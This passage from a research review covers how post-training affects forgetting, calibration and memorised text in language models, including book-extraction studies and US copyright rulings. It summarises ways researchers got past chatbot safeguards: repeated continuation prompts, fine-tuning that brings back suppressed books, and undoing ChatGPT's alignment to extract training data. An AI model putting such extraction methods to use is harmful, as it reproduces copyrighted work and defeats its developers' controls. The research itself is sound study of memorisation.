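Huan and colleagues also looked up the base model's rank for each token the trained models wrote. The average difference in rank was 0.98 after reinforcement learning and 10.6 after SFT on short solutions. A few large shifts can raise the average this much. It would also be 10.6 if 5% of tokens moved 212 places and the rest didn't move, so it doesn't contradict the small share of shifted tokens that Lin and colleagues found after SFT.

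The gap probably arises because reinforcement learning trains a model on text it already tends to write, while SFT here trained it on another model's text. The SFT model with long reasoning produced words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" when asked to write a resignation email. Its low scores on simple tasks may be partly due to this habit rather than to lost knowledge.

### Questions that a model no longer answers correctly

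Even if most next-token choices stay the same, a model may lose particular facts. An average score can hide this loss, because a newly correct answer about algebra cancels out a newly wrong one about history. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions before and after training in nearly 30 pairs of models. It counts a change from right to wrong as forgetting, and a change from wrong to right as backward transfer.

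Some answers change only because the model is guessing. With k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that will go from right to wrong by chance as

(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

The first factor estimates how many correct answers were lucky guesses. If a model scores 60% both times on questions with four options, chance accounts for 0.4 / 3 × 0.4, or 5.3%, of all questions. The researchers subtract this from the raw count.

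After the correction, the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B had lost 10.8% of questions and gained 11.4%. Its overall accuracy rose by only 0.6 percentage points, although more than a fifth of the answers had changed. The table gives the percentages lost and gained in each category for this model and a larger one.

| Category | Llama 3.1 8B: lost | Gained | Qwen2.5 32B: lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
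| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| Knowledge | 20.6 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 7.7 |
| Logic | 10.9 | 17.0 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| Language | 10.4 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 8.3 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Mathematics | 7.3 | 19.3 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| Common sense | 6.9 | 11.2 | 3.7 | 7.5 |
| Science and technology | 5.9 | 15.1 | 4.4 | 9.5 |
| All questions | 10.8 | 11.4 | 6.7 | 8.2 |

The largest losses appear to be in culture and knowledge, two categories with misleading names. "Culture" consists of two small tasks, one about recommending films and one about whether sentences about sport are plausible. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories, as well as general facts. Most of the questions about history, law and geography are under liberal arts, and those about medicine and physics are under science. Liberal arts and science, where the losses were between 4%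 and 8%, are a better guide to lost factual knowledge, and they suggest that the loss is modest.

Training for reasoning had a similar effect, with larger gains. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning lost 9.3% of questions compared with the base model and gained 15.4%. In mathematics, it gained 35.0%. Narrow training could do much more damage. OpenMath2, which starts from the same base model and specialises in mathematics, lost 28.8% and gained 4.2%.

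Harmon and colleagues point out that a model that answers wrongly may still have the knowledge but have become worse at giving the answer in the required form. They found that some models trained on code answered with a number when the test required a letter, or put the answer inside a program. Random sampling also adds some noise. INTELLECT-2 lost 1.3% of questions and gained 1.4%, even though reinforcement learning seems to have barely changed it. Some of the losses in the table are therefore suppression or noise, which this test can't separate from erasure.

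*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of behaviour, including languages, style and the ability to keep track of a conversation. The researchers gave seven models further training on legal or medical data and compared SFT with DPO. The models had already been through instruction tuning, so the results show the effects of additional training on tuned models rather than base models.

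SFT lowered scores the most, by an average of 12.7% in a comparison under matched conditions, while DPO lowered them by 2.7%. After SFT on legal data, the Llama models' scores fell by 29.4% on multilingual tasks, and their answers became 35.8% less wordy. Their scores for knowledge and basic skills fell by only 4.3%, mainly because of lower scores in mathematics and code.

Applying DPO after SFT reversed some of the damage. The Llama models' instruction-following scores were 13.5% below the original level after SFT, but only 1.7% below it after DPO. The recovery suggests SFT had suppressed the ability, though DPO may also have retaught some of it.

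Thede et al. and Huan et al. both found that SFT does more harm than training on preferences or rewards. Harmon et al. saw little difference between SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning. This may be because Harmon et al. tested finished models, whose developers had chosen broad data and tuned the training to avoid such losses, while the other two teams ran controlled experiments with narrower data.

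### Does a post-trained model still favour probable text?

A base model learns which sequences of words are common, and this can affect its accuracy even on tasks where their probability should make no difference. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable one, even though the decoding rule was the same. In 2024, the team tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which did much better overall but still made more mistakes when the correct output was improbable.

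In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found a related effect in newer post-trained models from the Qwen3 family. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because the answer is "accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always chose "a", which is much more common than "an" in English. Larger models did better, and the one with 14 billion weights produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

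In a similar test on "is" and "are", the smaller models could sometimes work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". Hanna and Ameisen also found internal features that represented the planned word, such as "accountant". When they made these features five times stronger, the models chose "an" more often, but their use of "a" hardly changed. The models wrote the more common word by default and needed the planned word only to choose the less common one.

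This test involves a choice between two short words, so it is weaker evidence than the cipher experiment, which depended on the probability of a whole answer. It still shows that small models keep a preference for common text after post-training, and that larger models overcome it more often.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 0.6 are correct 60% of the time. Pretraining encourages this. Suppose a model answers many questions with two possible answers, and its first choice is correct 60% of the time. If it can't distinguish the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong, it minimises the average loss, −log p, by giving its first choice a probability of 0.6.

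Training on rewards has a different optimum from pretraining. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the first choice has an average reward of 0.6 and the second 0.4. With β = 0.1, the RLHF formula multiplies the odds of the first choice by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. The model's probability for that choice rises from 0.6 to 0.92, although the choice is still correct only 60% of the time. The pretraining loss on these questions would increase from 0.67 to 1.05.

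OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that post-training made the model's probabilities match its accuracy less closely. On a subset of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the average gap between probability and accuracy was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues studied free-text answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. In base models, the share of samples in the largest group was a good guide to whether that answer was correct. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning made this share an unreliable guide.

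Lin and colleagues' comparison would miss this change. In the two-answer example, the first choice is the same before and after training, so their method would record the position as unchanged even though the probability of that choice has risen from 0.6 to 0.92.

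## How much less do post-trained models recite their training text?

Post-trained models recite much less than base models when given only the opening of a memorised passage. In one family of models, post-training reduced the share of book passages that the model continued nearly correctly from 16.0% to 1.2%. But when a user asked for a famous poem or the start of a classic book, the final model still quoted it as well as the base model did. The size of the reduction depends on the text tested, how closely the output has to match it, and how each model is prompted.

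### Measuring recitation

Researchers usually test memorisation by taking 100 tokens from a training document, giving the model the first 50 and comparing its next 50 with the original. Most studies count only exact matches, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). This test measures discoverable memorisation, meaning memorisation that researchers test for by supplying the true opening. Memorised text appears less often without that help. Nasr and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo 6B, an open base model, with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and generated several hundred billion tokens. Only 35% of the passages the model was known to complete from their true openings appeared in this output.

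Some studies also count near-copies, often with a score called ROUGE-L. The score is the length of the longest series of words or tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the original. Suppose the original continues "the cat sat on the old mat" and the model writes "the cat lay on the mat". Five of the original's seven words match in order, so the score is 0.71. Chen and colleagues count a passage as recited if the score is above 0.5. This rule catches copies with a few changed words, but common words such as "the" and "of" also help unrelated text reach the threshold.

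Even exact matches are weak evidence of memorisation when they are short. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested the base version of Olmo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training cutoff. Given 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next 10 exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones. It couldn't have memorised the newer passages, so guessing could explain about a quarter of the matches on the training passages.

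With 50-token continuations, only 0.74% of training passages matched, but almost none of those matches could be guesswork. Only one newer passage matched, and it contained text from before the cutoff. Requiring a long exact match therefore misses some memorised text but rarely counts predictable text as memorised.

### How much of a book a base model can recite

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time. At each position, they calculated the probability that the model would continue the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50. This takes no sampling, because the model only has to process the true text once.

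A continuation counted as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall in at least one extractable continuation.

Coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 96.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and still 43.3% when the researchers required a probability of at least 50%. The model could also produce a nearly exact copy of the whole book from its first few words. By contrast, *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, had coverage below 0.4% in every model at every reported threshold. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2% in Llama 3.1 70B. The model had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but this average is a poor guide to how much of any particular book it had memorised.

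The result also depends on the model and on how much of the book it receives. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% in Llama 3.1 70B but 5.8% in Qwen2.5 72B, a model of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token openings to nearly 80% with 800-token openings. Longer openings had no such effect for a novel published after Llama's training, from which only the copyright notice and popular quotes could be extracted. The extra recitation from *Beloved* therefore seems to come from memory rather than better guessing.

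Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues later set each book's memorisation threshold using the probability the model gave to passages from a newer book by the same author. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was in passages that would almost certainly appear within 100,000 attempts. Even in a base model, most of the memorised text was too improbable to appear in practice.

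### What happens at each training stage

The book experiments cover only base models, because the test requires a direct continuation and a chatbot replies in a conversational style instead. To study post-training, Chen and colleagues compared the Llama 3.1 8B base model with two checkpoints from Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe. One checkpoint had only SFT, and the other also had DPO and reinforcement learning. All figures in the table are percentages.

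| Test | Base model | After SFT | After DPO and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages recited from their openings | 33.4 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| Book passages recited from their openings | 16.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Eleven-word runs in creative writing that also occur in the Pile | 17.3 | 15.0 | 8.7 |
| Famous texts quoted correctly on request | 26.5 | 30.0 | 28.0 |

In the web test, the model received 64 tokens and had to produce the next 32. In the book test, it received 200 and had to produce the next 50. Both tests used the ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5. The web passages come from a public challenge on extracting training data, so 33.4% is not an estimate of how much of the web the model has memorised.

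Recitation of books fell by 92% over all of post-training, but recitation of web pages fell by only 40%. One possible reason is that the web test is easier to pass by guessing. A model needs to get just 17 of 32 tokens right, in the correct order, and web pages contain a lot of standard wording, such as licences and terms of use. Without a comparison group of unseen pages, it isn't clear how much of the remaining 19.9% is memorised.

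SFT accounts for nearly all of the fall for books and most of it for web pages, but it did little to reduce copying in creative writing. The share of matching eleven-word runs fell for poems, from 12.4% to 7.1%, but rose slightly for stories, from 17.3% to 19.8%, and for speeches, from 22.3% to 23.3%. These three shares average 16.7% after SFT, while the paper's main results give 15.0%, but the overall fall is small either way. After DPO and reinforcement learning, the shares were 7.5% for stories, 1.8% for poems and 16.8% for speeches.

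A likely explanation for this difference is that SFT mainly makes the model reply to a bare passage instead of continuing it. If a user asks for a story, both the base model and the SFT model write one, so the SFT model's tendency to reply doesn't stop it from using familiar phrases. DPO and reinforcement learning compare or score whole answers, which could change the wording further into the answer.

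The creative writing figures are also the weakest evidence about memorisation. In the Wikipedia test, a ten-token match had to continue one particular passage exactly, and good guesses still produced many matches. The eleven-word runs in the creative writing test are somewhat longer, but they can match text anywhere in the Pile. Some of the fall may therefore come from the final model using fewer stock phrases rather than reciting fewer memorised passages.

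The 8-billion-weight model had memorised relatively little of the books to begin with, but a much larger model shows a similar drop. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a book's words that fall in matching runs of at least five words. This share reached 92.0% in the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and was between 10.5% and 24.5% in the instruction-tuned version. Further fine-tuning brought much of the text back.

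### Why requested quotations survive

For the quotation test, Chen and colleagues asked the models for a named poem or the first 100 words of a named book, all in the public domain. An answer counted as correct if its first 50 words had a ROUGE-L score above 0.5. The success rate was slightly higher after post-training, even though the model had become much less likely to recite a book when given only its opening.

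The RLHF formula allows this because the reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, training made an assistant-style reply to a book's first line 22,000 times more likely relative to recitation. If the user instead asks for the passage and only the exact text earns a reward of 1, training makes recitation 22,000 times more likely relative to every other answer. The same model can learn both responses. SFT can have a similar effect if its examples include replies that recite text on request but none that continue a passage without being asked.

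The figures fit this explanation, but they don't prove that the model still stores the passages it stopped reciting. The quotation test uses famous poems and books, while the other tests use different passages from books and web pages. A model could still store Poe's "The Raven" and have forgotten a less familiar page. Famous works also occur many times in the training data, so they are probably among the texts a model is least likely to forget.

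The base model's score of 26.5% may also understate how much text it memorised, because a base model sometimes continues a request instead of answering it. SFT makes the model more likely to attempt the quotation, which would raise the score even if it had memorised no more text. The stable success rate could therefore mask a small loss of memorised text. Researchers could test this by giving the base model a few example requests, each followed by its quotation, to make it more likely to attempt the task without changing its weights.

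### Commercial chatbots

In a 2023 test, gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT, recited very little text, but Nasr and colleagues later got it to output memorised text far more often. In the first test, they asked the model to write a few random words and continue from there. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to a 50-token sequence copied from their nine-terabyte collection of web text. The figure was at least 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a similar OpenAI model that continues raw text. On this test, the chat model appeared to be about 50 times more private than earlier models.

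The contrast between these two OpenAI models also suggests that the chat format matters. Judging by its name, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had also been instruction-tuned, yet it had the highest rate of any model in that part of the study, including the base models. A chat template puts the assistant marker before the model's first word, so a user can't make the model continue a text directly. In one test, the researchers gave the chatbot a memorised sentence about the BBC that broke off just before the number of staff and asked it to continue. It replied that the user had not given complete information about staff numbers.

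Later chatbots can still recite long passages in response to a plain request. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave chatbots the start of a book, asked them to continue the text exactly and then kept asking for more (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused the plain request.

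The study measures near-verbatim recall, the share of the book that appears in the output in long, nearly exact blocks. Short matches don't count, so common phrases can't explain the results. The results are far above the 1.2% for Tulu 3, but the two tests differ in several ways. The commercial models are probably much larger, and larger models memorise more. The request also made clear that the user wanted the original text, so the test is closer to Chen and colleagues' quotation test than to their test with bare openings.

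*Harry Potter* was an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven in-copyright books, and most of the experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. They had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised well, so a random selection would probably give even lower results. But 10% of a 90,000-word novel is still 9,000 words. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the results can't be used to rank the models by how much they have memorised.

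Few recitation rates have been published for models released in 2026, but programming provides some evidence. The benchmark SWE-Bench Verified tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software projects. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI retracted it in 2026 after finding that frontier models reproduced the reference solutions word for word or nearly so. This shows that recent post-trained models still recite, but it gives no rate to compare with the base models'.

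Post-training may even encourage models to recite memorised solutions to programming problems. RLVR rewards any solution that passes the tests, whether memorised or original, so it could make a correct memorised solution more likely. The reward reduces recitation only where the memorised text is a poor answer.

### Prompting both models fairly

Most comparisons between base models and chatbots change both the weights and the prompt format. The chat model may recite less simply because the opening of a passage arrives as a user's message and no longer looks like the start of a document. The lower rate accurately describes what users will see, but it doesn't separate the effect of the new weights from that of the new format.

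In *ALPACA AGAINST VICUNA*, Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024) tested whether a different kind of prompt would make models reproduce more training text. They used several early open models, including Alpaca, Vicuna and Tulu, which are instruction-tuned descendants of the first Llama. Given only the original openings, the tuned models seemed to reproduce less training text than the base model. The researchers then used another language model to write instructions that would lead each tuned model towards the original text. Tulu's average ROUGE-L score rose from 0.17 to 0.23 on books and from 0.27 to 0.36 on computer code. With these instructions, the tuned models reproduced more training text than the base model did when it continued the openings.

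An instruction can also reveal part of the answer. In the main experiments, the program that wrote the instructions had access to the full original passage. It lost points for copying the passage into the prompt, but a good description of the content could still help a model guess the wording. Kassem and colleagues checked this using passages from both inside and outside the training data. The average score was 0.233 for training passages and 0.167 for the others, so more than two thirds of the score on training passages would have occurred without any memorisation.

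To illustrate the problem with an extreme case, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned Olmo 2 32B whole passages and asked it to repeat them. It reproduced training passages and unseen passages at the same rate, since it only had to copy the prompt. A base model may do worse on this task because it follows instructions less reliably, which would make the tuned model appear to have memorised more.

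Kassem and colleagues' results therefore show that prompting with raw openings can underestimate what a tuned model has memorised, though by an uncertain amount. The researchers also warn that their findings do not mean instruction-tuned models recite more in ordinary use. Few users would write prompts like theirs, and the method requires at least part of the text being recovered.

A similar problem affects tests of factual recall. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), a base model completing text scored 0.116 higher than an instruction-tuned model from the same family answering through a chat interface. The base model did better on every type of fact tested. The paper concludes that facts the base model can recover become extremely rare in the tuned model's output. But the experiment changed both the model and the interface, so the difference in scores alone can't show how much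 each contributed.

A fairer comparison would give both models each passage in two forms, as a raw opening and as a request inside the chat template, and then repeat the test with similar passages from outside the training data. The difference between the two models on the same prompt would show the effect of post-training, and the unseen passages would show how much of each score came from guessing or from hints in the prompt.

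## Is the memorised text erased or only harder to reach?

Much of the memorised text stays in a model's weights after post-training, at least for well-known books. Two groups of researchers took post-trained models that recited almost nothing and trained them a little further on other books. The models then recited passages that the new training data did not contain. They usually recited less than the base models. The experiments can't show whether post-training erased the rest or only made it harder to reach. The answer matters in court because judges in Munich have ruled that memorised text inside a model is itself a copy.

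### What further training should do in each case

Suppose a base model reproduces a chapter of a novel but its post-trained version doesn't. Researchers then lightly retrain the post-trained model on text that contains nothing from the novel. This may bring the chapter back if post-training only suppressed it, since the retraining only has to reverse a change in behaviour. An erased chapter can't return this way, because its words are in neither the weights nor the new data.

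| Model that gets the retraining | Text tested | If post-training suppressed the text | If post-training erased the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained model | Books the base model recites | Recitation rises towards the base model's level | Recitation stays low |
| Base model | The same books | Little change | Little change |
| Either model | Books absent from the training data | No recitation | No recitation |

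The last two rows are controls. If the retraining also made the base model recite more, it might draw memorised text out of any model, and we could learn little about post-training from the post-trained model's gain. If scores rose for books the model had never seen, the retraining would be improving the model's guesses or its imitation of literary prose.

A long exact copy is strong evidence that the text was in the weights. One copied run from *The Handmaid's Tale* in the experiments below is 425 words long. Even a model that guessed each next word correctly half the time would have about one chance in 10¹²⁸ of reproducing it. Failure to recover a text is much weaker evidence that it was erased. The retraining also has to be light, because it could itself damage memorised text. Both Huan et al. and Thede et al. found that narrow SFT can damage abilities a model already had.

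### Fine-tuning on one author and testing another

Liu and colleagues ran this kind of test on 81 in-copyright books by 47 authors, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. For 30 of the books, they fine-tuned the models on other books by the same author. For the other 51, none of which are by Haruki Murakami, they fine-tuned the models only on Murakami's books. The test prompts described what happens in an excerpt but did not supply its text.

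The researchers measured coverage, the percentage of a book's words that fall in a matching run of at least five words in any of the model's outputs. They took 100 outputs for each excerpt and left out phrases that the prompt already contained. This measure is looser than Cooper and colleagues' coverage, which required exact continuations of 50 tokens.

Before the extra training, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.36%, and it never copied more than 26 words in a row. It wrote its own versions of the excerpts rather than refusing the requests. For the opening of Sally Rooney's *Normal People*, it had the same two characters discuss the same exam results, but in long, ornate sentences unlike Rooney's.

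After fine-tuning on Murakami, GPT-4o copied long stretches of some books and very little of others.

| Book | Coverage before (%) | Longest copied run before (words) | Coverage after (%) | Longest copied run after (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9 | 11 | 91.9 | 394 |
| *Twilight* | 9.9 | 20 | 85.9 | 462 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8 | 15 | 79.2 | 467 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3 | 18 | 72.3 | 425 |
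| *Between the World and Me* | 4.8 | 13 | 53.8 | 354 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2 | 12 | 43.0 | 17 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3 | 13 | 25.4 | 15 |

Gemini also reached 85.1% on *Sapiens*, although an output filter blocked some of its responses and lowered its scores elsewhere. Across the 51 books and three models, average coverage was 48.5%.

Coverage overstates how much the models copied, because 77% of the matched words were in runs of only five to nine words, and many such runs are ordinary phrases. To estimate how much text matches by chance, Liu and colleagues compared 30 of the books with outputs that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books, and found an average coverage of 11.1%. GPT-4o's coverage before fine-tuning was 7.36%, which is below this level and so is not evidence of recitation.

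A model probably matches more of a book by chance when it writes about the same characters and events. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o matched 43.0% of *The Love Hypothesis*, a romance novel, without copying more than 17 words in a row. Some of this may be memory, but much of it could come from the genre's stock phrases and details in the prompt. Longer runs are better evidence of memory. Copied runs of more than 50 words made up 68.9% of *Coraline*, which neither chance nor a description of the plot can explain.

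### Where the recovered words came from

The descriptions in the prompts were fairly detailed, so they might have helped the models reconstruct the text. Liu and colleagues checked this with four measures of how much of an excerpt its description revealed, such as the share of the excerpt's names or content words. None correlated above 0.1 with the length of the longest copied run. The models also often recited passages from parts of the book that the prompt didn't describe, so the description couldn't have supplied their exact wording. These passages made up 39.9% of GPT-4o's copied runs longer than 20 words, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's.

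Murakami's books had no special effect either. The researchers tried five other randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors, and coverage differed from the Murakami results by only about 3% on average. The amount of text the model reproduced depended on the target book rather than on the author in the training data.

The researchers then tested *The Handmaid's Tale* after fine-tuning on two sets of texts that raise no copyright concerns. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels recovered about as much of the book as fine-tuning on Murakami's did. Woolf died 44 years before Margaret Atwood published *The Handmaid's Tale*, so her novels can't have supplied its sentences. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories, with as many examples as the Murakami set, raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long copies.

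Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap with the pretraining data, which almost certainly includes Woolf's novels and does not include the machine-written stories. They argue that training a model on text from its pretraining data also reactivates other memorised text, and they cite similar findings for personal details. However, the two sets also differ in style. The machine-written stories, from a collection called SimpleStories, are in simple prose, and training on them may move a model further from Atwood's style than training on Woolf does. Unpublished novels would be a better control, because they resemble the test books but can't have been in the pretraining data.

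A test can also easily miss memorised text that is still there. If the researchers had fine-tuned the models only on the machine-written stories, *The Handmaid's Tale* would have looked almost completely erased, even though the same models could recite hundreds of words of it after a different kind of fine-tuning.

### The base model as a reference point

GPT-4o has no public base version, so its results can't show how much text post-training had hidden. Llama 3.1 405B does have one. Its coverage fell from as much as 92.0% to between 10.5% and 24.5% with instruction tuning, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The base model copied stretches of up to 2,680 words. Two French novels followed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning text was in English.

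These figures strongly support suppression, but they don't give a recovery rate. The 92.0% is the base model's highest value, while the other figures are ranges across books, so subtracting 80.3 from 92.0 could compare two different books.

Liu and colleagues don't describe the base model's prompt alongside these figures, and the prompt could skew the comparison in either direction. If they gave the base model real text from the book to continue, it had more help than the other two versions, and the comparison would overstate how much text failed to return. If they gave it the same descriptions as the others, it may have recited less than it could, because base models often fail to follow an instruction to write an excerpt. The comparison would then understate how much text failed to return.

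### The same retraining for both versions

Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, ran the control missing from the Llama 405B comparison. They gave the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 70B the same extra training and tested both on nine public-domain books from Project Gutenberg.

The researchers prompted each model with 500 tokens from a book and compared its next 30 tokens with the original. In the tests before the extra training, the base model received the 500 tokens as raw text, while the instruct model received them inside a chat template. The initial difference between the two models therefore includes the effects of both the prompt format and the weights.

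The main score was Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct tokens that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in either. If the original continues "the cat sat on the old mat" and the model writes "the cat lay on the mat", they share four of seven distinct words, so the score is 0.57. The measure is less strict than an exact match because it ignores word order, so "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" would score 1.

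At first, the base model's median score was above 0.4 for five of the nine books, with a perfect 1 for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The instruct model scored low on all nine. Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on up to 1,000 passages from 43 other Gutenberg books. The base model's scores hardly changed. The instruct model's scores rose for the same five books that the base model could recite, and reached about 0.9 for *Alice*.

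The other four books stayed low in both versions. Two of them joined Project Gutenberg after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the other two are obscure, with two ratings or none on the review site Goodreads. All three rows of the earlier table therefore match the predictions for suppression.

The researchers also tested the retrained instruct model on a larger set of 32 books. *The Communist Manifesto* scored 0.95 and *Romeo and Juliet* 0.76. Scores stayed low for the five books that Project Gutenberg had added after the cutoff, regardless of how popular they were. This makes it unlikely that the retraining only made the model better at guessing how old books continue.

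Ma and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly changes how a model interacts with users and has little effect on what it has memorised. Their extra training taught the instruct model to continue a passage in a chat, where it would normally reply, so much of what the training reversed may be this habit of replying. The habit also seems to explain why post-trained models still quote a text on request but recite less of it when given only its opening.

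In one result, where each model wrote at length by feeding its own output back into the prompt, the instruct model's text had a higher Jaccard similarity than the base models' to the two books added late to Project Gutenberg. Ma and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may bring out newer memorised material. A simpler explanation is that a wider vocabulary raises Jaccard similarity. Over a long text, a fluent model that keeps using new words will match more of a book's distinct tokens than a model that repeats itself, even if neither has seen the book.

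### How little of the network had to change

Ma and colleagues also examined which weights the retraining changed. They had used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a correction to add to them. For a weight matrix W, the correction is

ΔW = (α / r) × BA

Here A and B are two narrow matrices that training adjusts, r is their shared inner dimension, and α is a scaling constant. The researchers set r to 16 and applied the method to 560 matrices across the model's 80 layers. They then divided each correction by the original weight to find its relative size.

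About 14% of the weights changed by more than 1%, and about 0.15% changed by more than 100%. The largest relative changes were concentrated in the earliest layers. In those layers, the share of strongly changed weights was about seven times higher in the attention blocks, which combine information from different tokens, than in the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.

This pattern fits suppression, because a small adjustment near the input could make the model treat a passage as something to continue. But it is weaker evidence than the recitation scores. A large relative change may have little effect if the original weight was close to zero. Ma and colleagues also don't compare these corrections with those from fine-tuning on an unrelated task, so the early layers may change most whatever the model is learning.

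The training passages came from other books, so the model could not have learned the text of *Alice* from them. This matters because small changes do not by themselves prove that the text was already in the model. In a network of this size, the method trains about 200 million parameters, which is enough to store many books.

Commercial models retain memorised text too. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) undid the alignment of ChatGPT and other proprietary models and recovered thousands of training examples.

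### Is the missing part erased?

Even after retraining, the instruct model in Ma and colleagues' experiment recited less of the memorised text than the base model. The retraining probably did little damage, since it hardly affected the base model's scores. So either post-training erased some of the text, or the retraining only partly restored access to it.

Failing to reach all the memorised text could easily produce a gap this large. Retraining on Liu and colleagues' machine-written stories restored far less than retraining on Woolf's novels, so the result depends heavily on the retraining text, and nobody knows which text would restore the most. Ma and colleagues always chose the model's top-ranked token, so if a single correct token ranked second, most of a 30-token match could be lost.

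Post-training may also erase some memorised text, since neither the SFT nor the RLHF objective does much to preserve it. Text that the base model memorised only weakly would presumably be lost first.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about weakly stored text. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a book's number of Goodreads ratings and how much of it the fine-tuned models recited, and Ma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.5 in their 32 books. The base model recites so little of an obscure book that there is hardly anything for post-training to reduce or retraining to restore. The evidence for suppression is therefore strong for *Alice* and *Coraline*, but it doesn't show what happens to a page that occurred only a few times in the training data.

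Two other measurements would help. Researchers could give both versions of the model the true text and compare the probability of each next token, as Cooper and colleagues did for base models. This would detect text that is still stored but is no longer the most likely output. They could also retrain the post-trained model on the missing passages and count how many examples it needs to relearn them. If it learned them much faster than comparable passages it had never seen, some trace must have remained.

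### What US courts ask about safeguards

Copyright gives authors control over copying, so a copy inside a model could matter even if users never see it. In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from" and consist of large strings of numbers. Liu and colleagues quote this statement and a similar one from Google.

This position is reasonable for most of the training data. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while its 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens would take up roughly 24 terabytes at four bytes per token, so the model can't contain all of that text. Cooper and colleagues also found that memorisation was rare when they tested randomly chosen book passages.

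However, the position is wrong as a claim about every text. A model that recites hundreds of consecutive words from a book after further training on other books must have held those words in some form. This is true even though weights are numbers, because every digital file consists of numbers. It is more defensible to say that a model stores a small and uneven selection of its training text, mixed with everything else it has learned.

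In the United States, the dispute is mainly about fair use, an exception to copyright that judges apply by weighing four factors, including how much of the work the defendant used and the effect on the market for it. In 2025, federal courts ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* that training on books was fair use. According to Liu and colleagues, whose team includes a copyright scholar, both rulings relied on a lack of evidence that the models' outputs reproduced the books. Cooper and colleagues could extract little of Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which is consistent with that lack of evidence.

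In *Kadrey*, the court ruled for Meta on fair use. In *Bartz*, the court did not extend its ruling to pirated copies, and Anthropic settled those claims. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Rio Times, 2026) reports that the settlement was for $1.5 billion and received final approval in July 2026. *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* (Law360) reports that the Third Circuit appeals court ruled against a legal research startup in 2026, but that the judges stressed it was not a generative AI case.

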